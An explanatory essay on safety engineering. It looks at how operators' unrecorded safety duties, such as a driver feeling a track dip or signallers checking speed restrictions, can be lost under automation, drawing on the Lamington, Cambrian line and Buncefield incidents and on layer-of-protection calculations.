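# Safety duties that human operators perform unnoticed, and what happens to them under automation

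## Safety cases, hazards and the people who run the system

Engineers who build railways, aircraft, chemical plants and cars have to show that a system will be acceptably safe before people use it. Some of that safety comes from the operator, the person who runs or supervises the system, such as a driver, pilot, signaller or control-room worker. When a machine takes over from the operator, its designers work from a description of the job. Operators also do things that the description leaves out, and those can disappear without anyone deciding to drop them.

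On the morning of 31 December 2015, a driver took a passenger train at 110 mph over Lamington viaduct, which carries the main line from Glasgow to London across the River Clyde. About a minute later he radioed the signaller about the rail on the bridge, saying "I've never noticed it before, but there was a bit of a dip". Eighteen trains had crossed since midnight without incident. The signaller slowed the trains that followed, and three track workers drove out to look. They found only minor dips and cleared the line for full speed. Within minutes another train crossed at 110 mph, and the workers, still beside the track, saw its carriages moving up and down against each other. They slowed the traffic again, looked under the viaduct, and closed the line. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), in *Structural failure caused by scour at Lamington viaduct, South Lanarkshire* (2016),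 found that floodwater had scoured the river bed from beneath the central pier. Nobody was hurt, but repairs took more than seven weeks.

The driver's call put three people next to the failing bridge when the damage became visible, but it did not keep a fast train off the bridge. Drivers also do not reliably notice bad track. Two other drivers crossed at walking or cycling pace after the first report and felt nothing, and the driver of the second fast train recalled a slight dip only when his employer asked him about it in Glasgow.

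Noticing track defects is part of a human driver's job in Britain today. RSSB's *Preparation and movement of trains* (2026), part of the national Rule Book, requires drivers to report defects that they see, feel or hear. They must also report a ride that has become worse than they remember it at a particular place, which only someone who knows the route can do. Designers of automatic trains start from a different description of the job. An international standard for automated urban railways divides train operation into twelve basic functions, among them keeping a safe speed, controlling the doors and detecting fire or derailment. None of the twelve is noticing that the track feels wrong. The Office of Rail and Road, Britain's rail regulator, reprints the table of functions in its *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024). It evidently saw the gap, because its guidance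 adds some matters "indirectly addressed by the presence of a driver", with track defects first. The regulator says that anyone who runs trains without staff on board should consider how to cover these matters by other means, and it wants the result to be at least as good.

### Hazards, safety functions and safety cases

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm if nothing stops it. A bridge pier with no riverbed under it is a hazard, whether or not a train is coming. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity.

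Some industries define hazard more narrowly. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, set out the definitions in the main car-safety standards, one of which, ISO 26262, limits hazards to harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. A driverless taxi that blocks a fire engine because it cannot determine what to do and stops in the road may be working exactly as designed. An analyst who looks only for malfunctions would have no reason to record this as a hazard.

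Engineers record each hazard in a running hazard log, along with its estimated risk and the measures against it. The American military calls its version a hazard tracking system, according to AcqNotes' *System Safety*, a reference page on defence procurement. Often the measure is a safety function, something the system does to stop a hazard from causing harm, such as braking a train that has passed a red signal. A safety integrity level (SIL) grades how reliably a safety function must work, from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. Each step up cuts the permitted chance of failure by a factor of ten and usually makes the function much more expensive to build and prove.

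That cost gives designers a reason to count on people. Cars have their own grading scheme, and one of its inputs is controllability, a rating of how likely the people involved are to avoid harm once a fault occurs. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, point out that counting on a competent driver generally lowers the integrity required of a component. A cheaper component is then acceptable partly because of the driver's skill.

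*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment. Somebody has to keep the system inside the environment for which the argument holds, and Koopman and Widen observe that engineers have often left this to the operator's judgment. Their example is a pilot, who is supposed to avoid flying in extreme conditions. Even a sound safety case for an aircraft can therefore depend on the pilot knowing when not to fly.

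### The order of preference

Engineers rank the measures they can take against a hazard. *MIL-STD-882C*, an older edition of the American military's system-safety standard, lists them in order: design for minimum risk, add safety devices, provide warning devices, and develop procedures and training. AcqNotes reports that a later edition orders its measures by decreasing effectiveness. Procedures come last because they work only if somebody carries them out every time, for as long as the hazard exists, whereas a hazard removed by design stays removed. Warnings have a similar weakness, and AcqNotes' *System Safety Precedence* describes them as susceptible to human error.

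Lamington viaduct had shallow foundations and stood on a river bend. Engineers replaced the deck in 1999 without dealing with the piers, which the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) counts as a missed opportunity. An assessment in 2005 put the bridge at high risk of scour. Network Rail, which owns the line, planned to build permanent scour protection in 2015 but postponed the work to 2016 because it lacked an environmental approval. Designers size such protection for a flood with a 1 in 200 chance of being exceeded in any year, which at this site is about 430 cubic metres of water per second. RAIB estimated that the actual flood peaked at 360. The bridge also had a sensor for measuring the water level remotely, but it was not in use.

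The remaining safeguard was a procedure that required staff to watch the river during floods and close the line once the water passed a set level. That had lapsed too, at Lamington and at more than 100 of the most vulnerable structures in Scotland, in part because Network Rail had lost knowledge of these structures and of who was responsible for them when it reorganised. So on the morning after the flood, the only protection the next fast train had from the scour was a driver who knew how that curve normally felt, and nobody had listed him as a safety measure.

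### Hidden duties

A hidden duty is anything an operator does that keeps risk down but is missing from the specification of the automated replacement. A duty can be hidden even if staff know it well. For example, the drivers' Rule Book includes reporting rough track, but the table of functions for automatic trains does not.

Hidden duties differ in how much trace they leave in the documents of the existing system:

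- Some are written as a procedure. Staff watch the river at a vulnerable bridge and close the line when the water passes a mark.
- Some are a number in a risk calculation. An analyst at a chemical plant divides the expected rate of tank overflows by ten, because a control-room worker will hear the alarm and shut the valve.
- Some are assumptions that nobody stated. The designer of a braking system takes it that a driver will press the pedal harder if the power assistance fails, an intervention that Koopman and colleagues list among those they have noted or experienced themselves.
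- Some are absent from every document. A driver sees a large building on fire a few streets ahead and takes another road.

The driver in the last example, from Koopman and Widen, is only trying to avoid a traffic jam. In doing so, she also keeps the street clear for the fire engines, but she would probably not think of this if asked to list her safety duties. Duties like this often rest on tacit knowledge, which people use reliably but cannot fully state.

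A credited duty is an operator's action that a safety case or risk calculation relies on, either explicitly or through an assumption. This includes following any procedures the case relies on, including the application conditions that a supplier requires the user to meet. An uncredited duty also lowers risk, but no safety document mentions it. If a credited duty is dropped when the operator leaves, an argument that was written down at least in outline no longer holds, and a careful reader could in principle notice. The documents remain as accurate as before if only an uncredited duty is dropped.

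A safety argument can depend on unstated assumptions that its reader cannot see. Koopman and colleagues describe a company that fits self-driving equipment to an existing car without access to the carmaker's safety analysis. Its engineers may have to guess which faults the carmaker expected a driver to handle. Roads as a whole have a similar problem. Monkhouse, Rivett and Blackburn (2025), in *The Bigger Picture of Safety on Roads*, describe the traditional case for road safety as effectively an undocumented argument, in which engineers have recorded some assumptions and overlooked others.

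### The argument

The claim that automation drops safety duties can be set out as four premises and a conclusion.

1. A system's safety record depends partly on duties that its operators perform.
2. Some of these duties are missing from the specification of the automated replacement.
3. Automation performs what its makers specified or trained it to do.
4. Nobody else takes up the missing duties.

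Therefore those duties are dropped, unless someone finds them and reassigns them.

An automated system can lose these duties and still be safer overall, because automation can remove more risk than the duties kept out. Losing a duty is worrying when its hazard remains, but not every lost duty needs a new holder. A railway that puts barriers with doors along its platforms has much less need of anyone to watch for people falling onto the track, because its engineers now control that hazard by a method higher in the order of preference.

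Many cases like Lamington support the first premise. In January 2022 a driver near Haddiscoe, in the east of England, saw floodwater on the line and stopped, then noticed the stones under the track washing away beneath the train. When the driver tried to move back, the train began to lean. The driver judged it too dangerous to continue, and the crew got all five passengers off, according to RAIB's *Embankment washout under a passenger train at Haddiscoe* (2023). The objection is that operators also cause accidents, and Koopman and Widen concede that human drivers make every type of mistake they hold against driverless taxis. Reports of rough track can also fail. A driver reported a rough ride before a derailment at Donington, but according to Network Rail's *Lessons Learnt from a Formal Investigation* (2013), the driver and signaller never reached a clear understanding of where it was, and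 nobody inspected a nearby stretch of track already known to be poor. These failures don't refute the premise, which requires only that some duties work some of the time, but they do affect how much harm losing those duties would do.

One objection to the second premise is that a good specification may be complete, at least where the surroundings are simple enough. McDermid and colleagues give London's Docklands Light Railway as an example of automation in a controlled environment, where physical barriers block access to the tracks and signals govern the traffic, and they say that such systems have good safety records. The British regulator's guidance also shows that people can notice and fill a gap in a standard list, though how often they do so is unclear. In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Habli, Preston and Sujan (2025) think that safety work on autonomous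 systems often focuses narrowly on technical performance, although the systems operate within a wider human and organisational setting.

The third premise fits conventional software well but machine learning less well, because engineers train a machine-learning system on examples without fully defining what it should do. A system trained on human driving may therefore learn duties that nobody stated. If a duty is missing from the specification but present in the training data, it can survive even though the first three premises are all true. To rule this out, the second premise would have to cover training as well, and whether it then holds will depend on the duty. Koopman and Widen note that a vision system trained on too few people in yellow clothing might fail to recognise a construction worker directing traffic. Drivers feel a bridge sinking far less often than they see people in yellow,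 so the rarest duties are probably the hardest to learn by example.

Someone else may step in, but MISRA, a consortium of vehicle manufacturers, suppliers, consultancies and academics, doubts that this can be taken for granted on the roads. Its *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) describes organisations that each address their own concerns and make assumptions about the others' work, with no single body responsible for checking that the assumptions hold. Supervisors in a control room or remote operations centre might pick up what the machine misses. Koopman and Widen accept remote teams as an interim measure, but add that large-scale deployment requires keeping their interventions to a minimum. Distance also limits what a supervisor can notice. The signaller responsible for Lamington sat in a control centre in Motherwell and learned of the dip because a driver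 felt it and called him.

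## Hazards closed by a written procedure

The instruction to watch the river at Lamington belonged to the railway that had to carry it out, but many other safety procedures start with a supplier. For example, when a company that builds signalling equipment finds a hazard that its design does not remove, it writes an instruction for the user. Once the user adopts it, engineers can close the hazard in their log.

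### From the safety case to the rule book

Railway engineers call such an instruction a safety-related application condition. *Safety-Related Application Conditions* (Bitsch, Feucht and Gough, 2009) defines it as a safety rule that a system's user must follow and is responsible for following, and that covers a hazard the system's own characteristics do not. For example, a railway has to switch each set of points, the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another, at least once every twelve months. Otherwise a fault in the switching circuit could go unnoticed until a train ran over points lying the wrong way. Maintenance engineers also have to run a test program on one device once a year, because the supplier calculated its hazard rates on the assumption that no fault would stay undetected for longer. If they skip the test, the figures in the safety case no longer hold, even though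 the device is unchanged.

EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related electronic signalling, makes these conditions compulsory. Under the 2003 edition, which Bitsch and colleagues describe, a system's safety case must show that the builders have either fulfilled every condition that came with its parts or passed it on to the next user. For example, the maker of a computing platform may require that it restart only after a full hardware reset, and the firm that develops an application for the platform can build that in. A condition that no firm meets by engineering is passed on to the railway and becomes a line in an operating manual or a maintenance schedule.

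According to BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026), the British version, the European standards body CENELEC approved a new edition of the standard in April 2026, and countries have until 31 May 2029 to withdraw conflicting standards. The contents list of CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026) includes a clause on managing application conditions, with an example template for writing them. The new edition does not necessarily apply to systems that railways accept before the 2029 date, so conditions written under older editions will probably be in use for a long time. The 2024 draft that CENELEC circulated for comment defines a function as an action or activity that "technical means or human beings" can perform. A design can therefore assign a function to a signaller with a procedure instead of a circuit.

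A hazard log does not always clearly distinguish hazards closed by a design change from those closed by an application condition, a rule that people must follow. UNISIG, the industrial consortium that writes the specifications for the European Train Control System, closed at least three hazards in January 2011 by changing the specification, according to the revision history of its *ETCS Hazard Log* (2022). A hazard closed by an application condition can have the same status in the log, but it reopens whenever somebody forgets the rule. Ireland's rail regulator, CRR, expects companies to maintain the hazard record throughout the life of the equipment. Once the equipment is in service, they may do this by managing open hazards and the related conditions through their ordinary safety management. Hazards closed by an application condition are probably more accurately described as open.

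### How conditions fail

A safety requirement can first be lost when the user writes operating rules from the supplier's document. Bitsch and colleagues cite a court judgment on the 2006 accident involving the Transrapid, a magnetic-levitation train, in Emsland, Germany. The manufacturer's regulations required staff to set an electronic route gate during shunting, but the operating rules did not include this requirement.

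Other difficulties arise when a supplier writes the condition. An engineering team under pressure may find it more comfortable to write a condition for somebody else than to solve the problem in its own equipment, though solving it there is often easier. Bitsch and colleagues think that adding conditions can reduce safety, even though a safety manager may believe each one increases it, because users who receive a great many conditions, some of them unnecessary or unintelligible, stop taking any of them seriously. Product managers tend to make the opposite mistake and leave out conditions that customers might dislike. A condition can also be so ambiguous that the user wrongly believes it has been met.

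A written procedure prevents a hazard only if staff keep following it. Bitsch and colleagues draw on the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's analysis of the Chernobyl disaster, which found that people break safety rules when they can't see the reason for them, when following them takes extra effort, and when earlier violations had no bad consequences. So a good rule names the person who must act, asks only for what that person has the means and knowledge to do, and explains which hazard it prevents. The explanation also matters for automation, because a designer who finds an unexplained step in a signaller's instructions may take it for an old habit and leave it out of the new system.

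Suppliers also use conditions to work around defects. Bitsch and colleagues accept this only where the project can no longer change the equipment, and they want the defect to stay on record so that a later release can correct it and cancel the condition. That release may never come. Weits and Stanghellini (2019), in *Misuse of safety cases*, describe a signalling system with a minor error in its calculation of approach distances. These distances matter when a signaller cancels a route already set for a train, because a train that is too close may be unable to stop. The project left the calculation uncorrected and added a rule that the signaller could release a route manually only if he knew that no train was approaching, or that any approaching train was standing still. The rule stayed for a long time because the people responsible chose not to update an approved document, apparently the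 generic safety case for that type of installation.

Their choice made sense given what an update would have involved. Once an independent assessor has accepted a safety case, any change to the system invalidates the case unless the assessment starts again or somebody can show that the change is insignificant. Weits and Stanghellini, who work for an engineering consultancy and a signalling manufacturer, say that in practice it is hard to tell significant changes from insignificant ones, so the cautious reaction is to leave the system alone. Safety cases are also usually text documents full of references to other documents, and somebody has to check all of these again. An approval process meant to protect safety can keep a known error in service and leave a signaller to compensate for it. How often this happens is unclear. The two engineers warn that they have simplified their examples and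 "maybe even distorted" them, and they do not name the railway.

### The Cambrian Coast line

The Cambrian lines, which run from Shrewsbury to the west coast of Wales, have used a pilot installation of the European Rail Traffic Management System since 2011. The system replaces lineside signals with a screen in the driver's cab. The radio block centre, a computer at the Machynlleth control centre, sends each train its permission to proceed and its speed limits, and equipment on board checks the train's speed against them. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (RAIB, 2019) explains how the system lost all its temporary speed restrictions one night while the signallers' display showed them in place.

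There were seven temporary speed restrictions, all on the coastal branch. Each slowed trains on the approach to a level crossing so that people had time to see them and cross. Signallers entered the restrictions into a subsystem called GEST, which passed them to the radio block centre. The radio block centre kept permanent speed limits in memory that survived a restart but temporary ones in volatile memory, so GEST had to send them again after every restart.

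This reloading created a problem for the safety case. The European specifications required the control system to stop trains from exceeding their permitted speed with an integrity of SIL 4, and made no exception for temporary restrictions. The highest tolerable rate for that hazard was two in a billion per train per hour, or about once in 57,000 years of continuous running. The supplier, Ansaldo STS (now part of Hitachi STS), had designed GEST only to SIL 2. To make up the difference, its designers required a signaller to compare the restrictions on the GEST screen with a printed list kept beside it after a restart. If they matched, the signaller clicked an icon to unlock the radio block centre, and trains could run.

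Shortly after 23:00 on 19 October 2017, a train at Machynlleth station requested part of a movement permission that it had already released and that another train now held. The radio block centre restarted itself, as its programmers intended in such conflicts. GEST did not send the restrictions, but its screen showed them all with green flags, which were meant to show that the radio block centre held the correct data, and the unlock button was active. The signallers authorised normal working at about 23:19, and the last three trains of the day continued.

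Service on the affected line began the next morning. Three trains ran over it without receiving their temporary speed restrictions, and none of the drivers reported a problem. At about 10:02 the fourth train passed through a 30 km/h restriction between Barmouth and Llanaber at roughly 80 km/h. Its driver then reported a fault with the information on his screen, and a technician investigated and found that no train was receiving any temporary restrictions. Several restarts did not restore them. Staff ran the trains by spoken and written instructions until they had cleared the GEST database, typed the restrictions in again and sent out a test train to confirm them. Nobody was hurt, and normal working resumed at 15:50.

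One part of GEST's software, called a thread, sent the restrictions to the radio block centre, compared the centre's reply with what the signallers had entered, and updated the flags on their screen. That thread had stopped, probably after reading a corrupted database entry. RAIB could not be certain, because staff had deleted the database and let the logs be overwritten while restoring the service. Two other threads kept exchanging signals with the radio block centre and the terminal every half second, so both connections appeared to be working. The terminal received new restriction data only when something had changed, so when it received none, it went on showing the green flags from before the restart.

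The fault produced small clues. In a normal restart, the flags turn red, disappear, and come back green one at a time. With this fault they all came back green at once, but nobody had asked the signallers to watch for that. The software would also have produced an "unknown exception" message on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally works. Neither the staff's training nor the supplier's manual mentioned such messages.

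### How the French line lost the same check

A French high-speed line between Paris and Strasbourg was to use GEST in much the same way, with temporary restrictions in volatile memory. But there, track maintenance staff entered the restrictions from a terminal some distance from the signallers' control centre. After each restart, the signallers would have had to ask the maintenance staff to check the restrictions and unlock the system. To avoid this inconvenience, the project moved the restrictions into non-volatile memory in the radio block centre, which managed them to SIL 4. The restrictions then survived a restart, and nobody had to check them.

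The French change removed a safety duty from human staff and made the railway safer because it also removed the hazard. This was partly luck, as RAIB found that the project had made the change to suit the way its staff were organised and had removed the weakness unintentionally.

Engineers could have made the same change in Wales even after the line opened. Ansaldo STS told RAIB that it had not considered this necessary, because the signallers' visual check already provided the cross-check. A procedure, the least preferred kind of safeguard, had therefore become the reason for not making a design change, the most preferred kind. The assessment did not expose the difference either. Much of the British safety case for GEST relied on documents from the French project. The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, asked for proof that the French version had been fully assessed, but closed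 its query after receiving a review by the French national railway that predated the memory change.

Automating the Welsh signallers' task without moving the data would not have prevented the failure on 19 October, and it would have removed a safeguard against other faults. GEST already contained an internal check that was supposed to activate the unlock button only when the restrictions matched, so a designer told to remove the human step might simply have let the software press the button. The internal check failed on 19 October along with everything else, so the trains would still have run without restrictions. The human check was worthless against this fault, but it could have caught others, such as a restriction that the screen correctly showed as missing. Someone reading the signallers' instructions would have seen only the removal of a click, not the loss of that protection.

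### What makes a human check count

If an upload fails with probability *p* and the signaller overlooks a failed upload with probability *q*, trains receive wrong data with probability *p* × *q*. SIL 4 is about a hundred times stricter than SIL 2, so *q* must be no more than roughly 1 in 100 for the check to make up the difference. But *q* depends on what the signaller sees when an upload has failed. On the Cambrian line, the fault that stopped the upload also kept the flags green, so for that fault *q* was 1, however careful the signaller was.

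The 2024 draft of EN 50129 defines common cause failures as failures of several items, otherwise considered independent, that result from a single cause. Engineers use the term for machines, but the same analysis should cover a person and the software whose output that person reads. The signallers had one independent source, the printed list, but their check could not detect the fault because they compared the list with a screen that no longer reflected the radio block centre's memory. The drivers were better placed to detect it because they still had to learn the restrictions from weekly printed notices and report any that their screens did not show, although the safety argument did not rely on their memory. Only one in four made such a report, after passing a restriction at well over twice the permitted speed.

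The need for independence also has to be written down where programmers will see it. In its hazard analysis, Ansaldo STS recognised that GEST might display the wrong restrictions, and required the display to match the data from the radio block centre. But neither the system requirements nor the software requirements stated that the display data had to take a different path from the upload. Engineers in France wrote the software requirements, and a team in Spain wrote the software. RAIB thinks the Spanish team probably did not know that separate paths were needed. The test meant to confirm the display requirement did not cover this kind of failure.

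This exposes a gap in how application conditions work. Bitsch and colleagues note that conditions pass upwards from a part to its user, whereas ordinary safety requirements pass downwards from the whole system to its parts. A human check needs both an instruction that the signaller look at the screen and a requirement on the programmers that the screen be accurate when the upload has failed. On the Cambrian line the instruction reached the signallers, but the matching requirement never reached the programmers in usable form. According to RAIB, either a separate data path or a monitor on the thread would have prevented the loss. Simon French, the Chief Inspector of Rail Accidents, drew a broader lesson in a statement published with the report: "Digital railways need to detect when they have failed". Stewart (2023), an official at the Office of Rail and Road, reports that the railway industry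 has since issued a standard on what buyers of such software must specify and check.

Time and training also matter, although the Cambrian incident is weaker evidence on both. RAIB's account does not suggest that the signallers were rushed. They had seven restrictions to compare, and the system gave trains no permission to move until the signallers had finished. The rule that Weits and Stanghellini describe is harder to follow, because at the moment the signaller wants to cancel a route, he must establish where every approaching train is and whether it is moving. Repetition might also make signallers less attentive. The Cambrian system restarted itself 10 to 12 times a year, which RAIB criticised because it placed an undesirable reliance on the signallers.

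The signallers knew what to compare and when, but not what a failed upload would look like. Nobody could have told them with confidence, because the supplier itself did not understand the fault. If their training had explained the normal sequence of flags and the reason for the check, a signaller might have wondered why seven green flags appeared together. That possibility is a weak basis for SIL 4, because training can help people use good information, but the information here was wrong.

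### When a procedure is the best control

Bitsch and colleagues regard application conditions as necessary, although they spend much of their paper on what goes wrong with them. A supplier cannot control how a customer maintains equipment or what the customer connects it to. Some conditions, such as switching a set of points once a year, are also cheap and easy to follow, while replacing them with a design change would be expensive and complicated. A railway that refused every system that depended on a procedure might keep older equipment that depended on more procedures.

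Procedures are also quick to introduce. Shortly after the incident, the Machynlleth control centre began requiring staff to enter all restrictions by hand after a restart and confirm them with a test train. It later replaced this with a second, deliberate restart, after which staff check the upload and then verify it on a separate data logger. Maintenance staff also confirm every day that trains are receiving the restrictions. The new procedure still relies on people, but the logger lets them check the data without depending on GEST's flags. RAIB nevertheless asked Hitachi STS for a technical solution at SIL 4, to end the reliance on procedures. The rail regulator reported that the company had changed the architecture of the GEST tools by March 2024 (ORR, 2024). Without the procedures, the line would have had little protection in the meantime.

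The reply is right that a procedure can be the best control available when a railway adopts it, but the procedure may stay long after something better becomes possible. The seven speed restrictions were stopgaps of this kind. Network Rail had introduced them between 2014 and 2016 and planned to close or upgrade the level crossings where it could. Under the industry standard, a temporary restriction should not normally last more than six months. All seven were still in force in October 2017, so the radio block centre was holding them in its temporary memory when it restarted.

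## An operator's response to an alarm, counted as protection

The signallers' check on the Cambrian line was an instruction. At fuel depots and chemical plants, the credit for a person's response to an alarm is often a number in a risk calculation, and that number helps determine how reliable the automatic protection has to be.

### How the calculation works

The usual method is layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, and several companies developed in the 1990s. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, explains it with the example of a petrol tank that a depot fills from ships. Chambers works for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. An analyst takes these steps:

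1. Choose one harmful outcome, such as a tank overflowing and the vapour exploding, and set a target frequency, the highest yearly rate that the company will accept.
2. List the initiating events, which would lead to that outcome if nothing stopped them, and estimate how often each one happens in a year.
3. Identify the independent protection layers that could stop each event, and estimate the probability of failure on demand for each layer, which is the chance that it does not work when needed.
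4. Multiply the frequency of each event by these probabilities, and by the chance of any circumstance that the harm requires, such as calm weather that lets vapour collect.
5. Add up the results and compare the total with the target. If the total is too high, the target divided by the total gives the largest probability of failure that a further layer may have.

The last figure determines the safety integrity level (SIL) of the additional layer. SIL 2 covers probabilities of failure between 0.001 and 0.01, and SIL 3 covers those between 0.0001 and 0.001.

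The depot in the example fills tanks 50 times a year. Before each delivery, staff pick a tank with enough free space and open the valves that lead to it. Chambers puts the chance of opening the valves to the wrong tank, which may already be full, at 1 in 200. That gives 50 × 0.005 = 0.25 such errors a year, or one every four years. He then gives the high-level alarm and the control-room worker who answers it a combined 0.1 chance of failing.

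This simplified calculation covers only this initiating event, leaves out the weather, and assumes that the company will accept one overflow in 10,000 years (0.0001 a year). The only other layer is an automatic trip, which shuts the valves without human help. The table shows how reliable the trip has to be. Both the target and the tenfold improvement in the last row are illustrative.

| Who does the work | Wrong line-ups a year | Chance that nobody acts on the alarm | Demands on the trip a year | Highest permitted chance that the trip fails |
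|---|---|---|---|---|
| People line up the tank and answer the alarm | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.004 (SIL 2) |
| People line up the tank, nobody answers the alarm | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.0004 (SIL 3) |
| Automation lines up the tank with a tenth of the errors, nobody answers the alarm | 0.025 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.004 (SIL 2) |

If no one answers the alarm, the trip has to reduce the risk by ten times as much. But the wrong line-up was itself a human error, so automation that makes it ten times rarer exactly offsets that loss. An analyst who counts only the lost alarm response will exaggerate the danger of automating the depot, and one who counts only the avoided errors will overlook it.

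The balance is harder to restore when there are several initiating events. Chambers' full example has five, and a far stricter target of one explosion in ten million years, because the blast could kill people outside the depot. Three are human errors: lining up the wrong tank, miscalculating the free space, and an error on the ship that sends too much fuel. These account for about 82% of the estimated frequency. The depot already has the alarm, a field operator who checks the level separately, and a basic automatic trip, and Chambers assigns each a failure probability of 0.1. The depot still needs another safety system with a failure probability of no more than 0.0046, which is SIL 2.

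Suppose the depot automates the choice of tank and the free-space calculation so well that both errors disappear, and then removes the control-room worker and the field operator. On Chambers' figures, the further system must then fail no more than about 0.00016 of the time, which is SIL 3. The requirement is stricter because the ship can still send too much fuel, and the two people had protected the tank against that mistake as well as the depot's own. A person who answers an alarm may be guarding against errors other than those that automation removes.

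### When a response counts as a layer

*HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016), a talk to human factors specialists, sets out the conditions for counting an operator as a protection layer. The operator's response must be independent of whatever started the problem and of every other layer. It must also be enough to prevent the accident on its own. Chambers describes this as "detect – think – do" and notes that companies often claim credit for detection alone. The company also needs records showing that the response meets these conditions.

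HSE would not count an operator's response to an alarm as protection if the operator relies on the ordinary control system's sensor and alarm display, activates equipment that belongs to another layer of protection, or has other demands on their time. These conditions are strict for a control room, where the same person usually runs the process and responds when it goes wrong.

Chambers' later example does not seem to meet them in full. Its field operator stops an overfill by setting off the automatic trip, so a jammed valve could defeat both layers. The calculation still multiplies 0.1 by 0.1, as though the layers were independent. The alarm also depends on the gauge that staff use to control the filling. Chambers gives the alarm no credit when the gauge fails, but does give it credit when staff line up the wrong tank, because the gauge on that tank still works. Even then, a worker who is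 sure he is filling one tank might mistake an alarm from another for a fault. Chambers says neither he nor HSE endorses the figures for use anywhere else.

The value of 0.1 is a limit on what a company may claim, rather than a measurement of how often people at the depot miss alarms. Chambers uses it because the gauge behind the alarm does not meet BS EN 61511, the process industry's standard for safety equipment, which allows no figure lower than 0.1 for an ordinary control system.

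### Where human error probabilities come from

Analysts can estimate error probabilities from a site's own records, but serious mistakes are rare and staff do not record all of them. Two established methods help to fill the gap. The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) begins with a basic error probability for a type of task and raises it for each condition that makes mistakes likelier, such as time pressure or a confusing display:

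*P* = *P*₀ × [1 + (*m*₁ − 1)*a*₁] × [1 + (*m*₂ − 1)*a*₂] × …

Here *P*₀ is the basic probability, *m* is the largest factor by which a condition can multiply it, and *a* is the analyst's judgment, from 0 to 1, of how strongly the condition applies. In a made-up example, a task has a basic probability of 0.003, and a condition that could triple it applies at half strength. The error probability is then 0.003 × [1 + 2 × 0.5] = 0.006.

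The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) divides a task into steps, assigns an error probability to each, and adjusts for dependence between them. Dependence matters most when one person checks another's work. The checker may have read the same wrong document, or may trust a colleague who is usually right. If a checker working independently would miss a mistake with probability *p* = 0.001, THERP's formula for moderate dependence, (1 + 6*p*)/7, raises that probability to about 0.14.

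Both methods need a careful description of the task and much judgment. In his 2016 talk, Chambers said that HSE wanted companies to combine them with task analysis, a structured study of what people actually do in the job, but that companies rarely did one. He also worried that focusing on the numbers can distract from finding ways to prevent the errors.

An operator's estimated reliability is also harder to check over time than a switch's, because there is no equally simple test for a person. If a switch fails unnoticed at a rate of λ a year and technicians test it every *T* years, its average probability of failure on demand is roughly λ*T*/2. With a rate of 0.1 a year and a yearly test, that is 0.05, and each test renews the basis for the figure. Chambers asked how anyone could establish that an operator maintains the reliability first estimated, and on his slide he put a question mark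 after the formula that equates human error probability with a machine's probability of failure.

### Buncefield

On the evening of 10 December 2005, staff at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hemel Hempstead, north of London, began filling Tank 912 with petrol from a pipeline. The delivery was 8,400 cubic metres, but the tank had room for only 4,971 before it reached its high-level alarm, so somebody had to switch the flow to another tank during the night. According to the High Court judgment on the claims that followed, *Colour Quest Ltd & Ors v Total Downstream UK Plc & Ors* (Steel, 2009), the tank's gauge stuck at 96% full soon after 03:00. The two supervisors on duty did not notice that the reading had stopped rising, and the alarms did not sound because they relied on the same gauge.

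An independent switch higher up should have sounded another alarm and closed the valves. It failed because its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, and nobody had fitted one. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official account of the causes by Britain's major-hazard regulators, reports that the manufacturer had not explained how important the padlock was. The maintenance contractor apparently thought it was there to prevent tampering. The automatic layer therefore also depended on a human duty that nobody at the depot knew about.

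The supervisors did not use the alarms in a way that an analyst would credit as protection. Data from the control system showed that they filled tanks far enough to set off a high-level alarm on more than 20% of occasions. The American Petroleum Institute's guidance warned against using high-level detectors to control routine filling, but Steel concluded that on the night of the accident one of the supervisors was relying on the alarms to know when to change tanks. A supervisor who works this way is no longer a separate layer of protection. When the gauge stuck, the depot lost both its means of controlling the filling and the warning that the control had failed.

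Management had made careful monitoring difficult. The system had one screen, and the display for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows. Supervisors worked 12-hour shifts, sometimes for 84 hours in seven days, and had no direct reading of the flow in the pipeline, which people at another site controlled. There were no written instructions for monitoring a fill. The gauge had also stuck 14 times since the end of August, according to the COMAH Competent Authority. That is about 50 times a year, whereas analysts often assume that such a gauge fails dangerously once in ten years. Not every episode was dangerous, since supervisors sometimes noticed and freed the gauge by raising it to the top and letting it settle, but they did not always log the fault. According to *The Buncefield Incident* (2013), a paper in *Measurement and Control*, the gauge stuck again after each visit by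 the contractor's engineers.

The supervisors had also brought a small alarm clock into the control room, mainly to track changes of fuel in another pipeline and occasionally to remind themselves that a tank was nearly full. Unlike the system's own alarms, the clock did not depend on the tank gauge. No written procedure required them to set these reminders, so this was an uncredited duty, and a designer working from the depot's procedures would not have known to replace it.

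A tanker driver gave a warning before the first explosion, but it is doubtful that he also pressed the fire-alarm button, although one account of the accident says he did. The court found that at 05:50 he told the supervisors about a strong smell of petrol and a strange white mist. By then the tank had been overflowing for at least 13 minutes, and perhaps for half an hour. A supervisor went out to look, and at 05:59 he radioed that a tank seemed to have split. The first explosion came at 06:01. According to the regulators' account, members of the public also noticed the cloud, and an unnamed person pressed the fire-alarm button at 06:01. Steel found that the fire pumps had been started from the control room.

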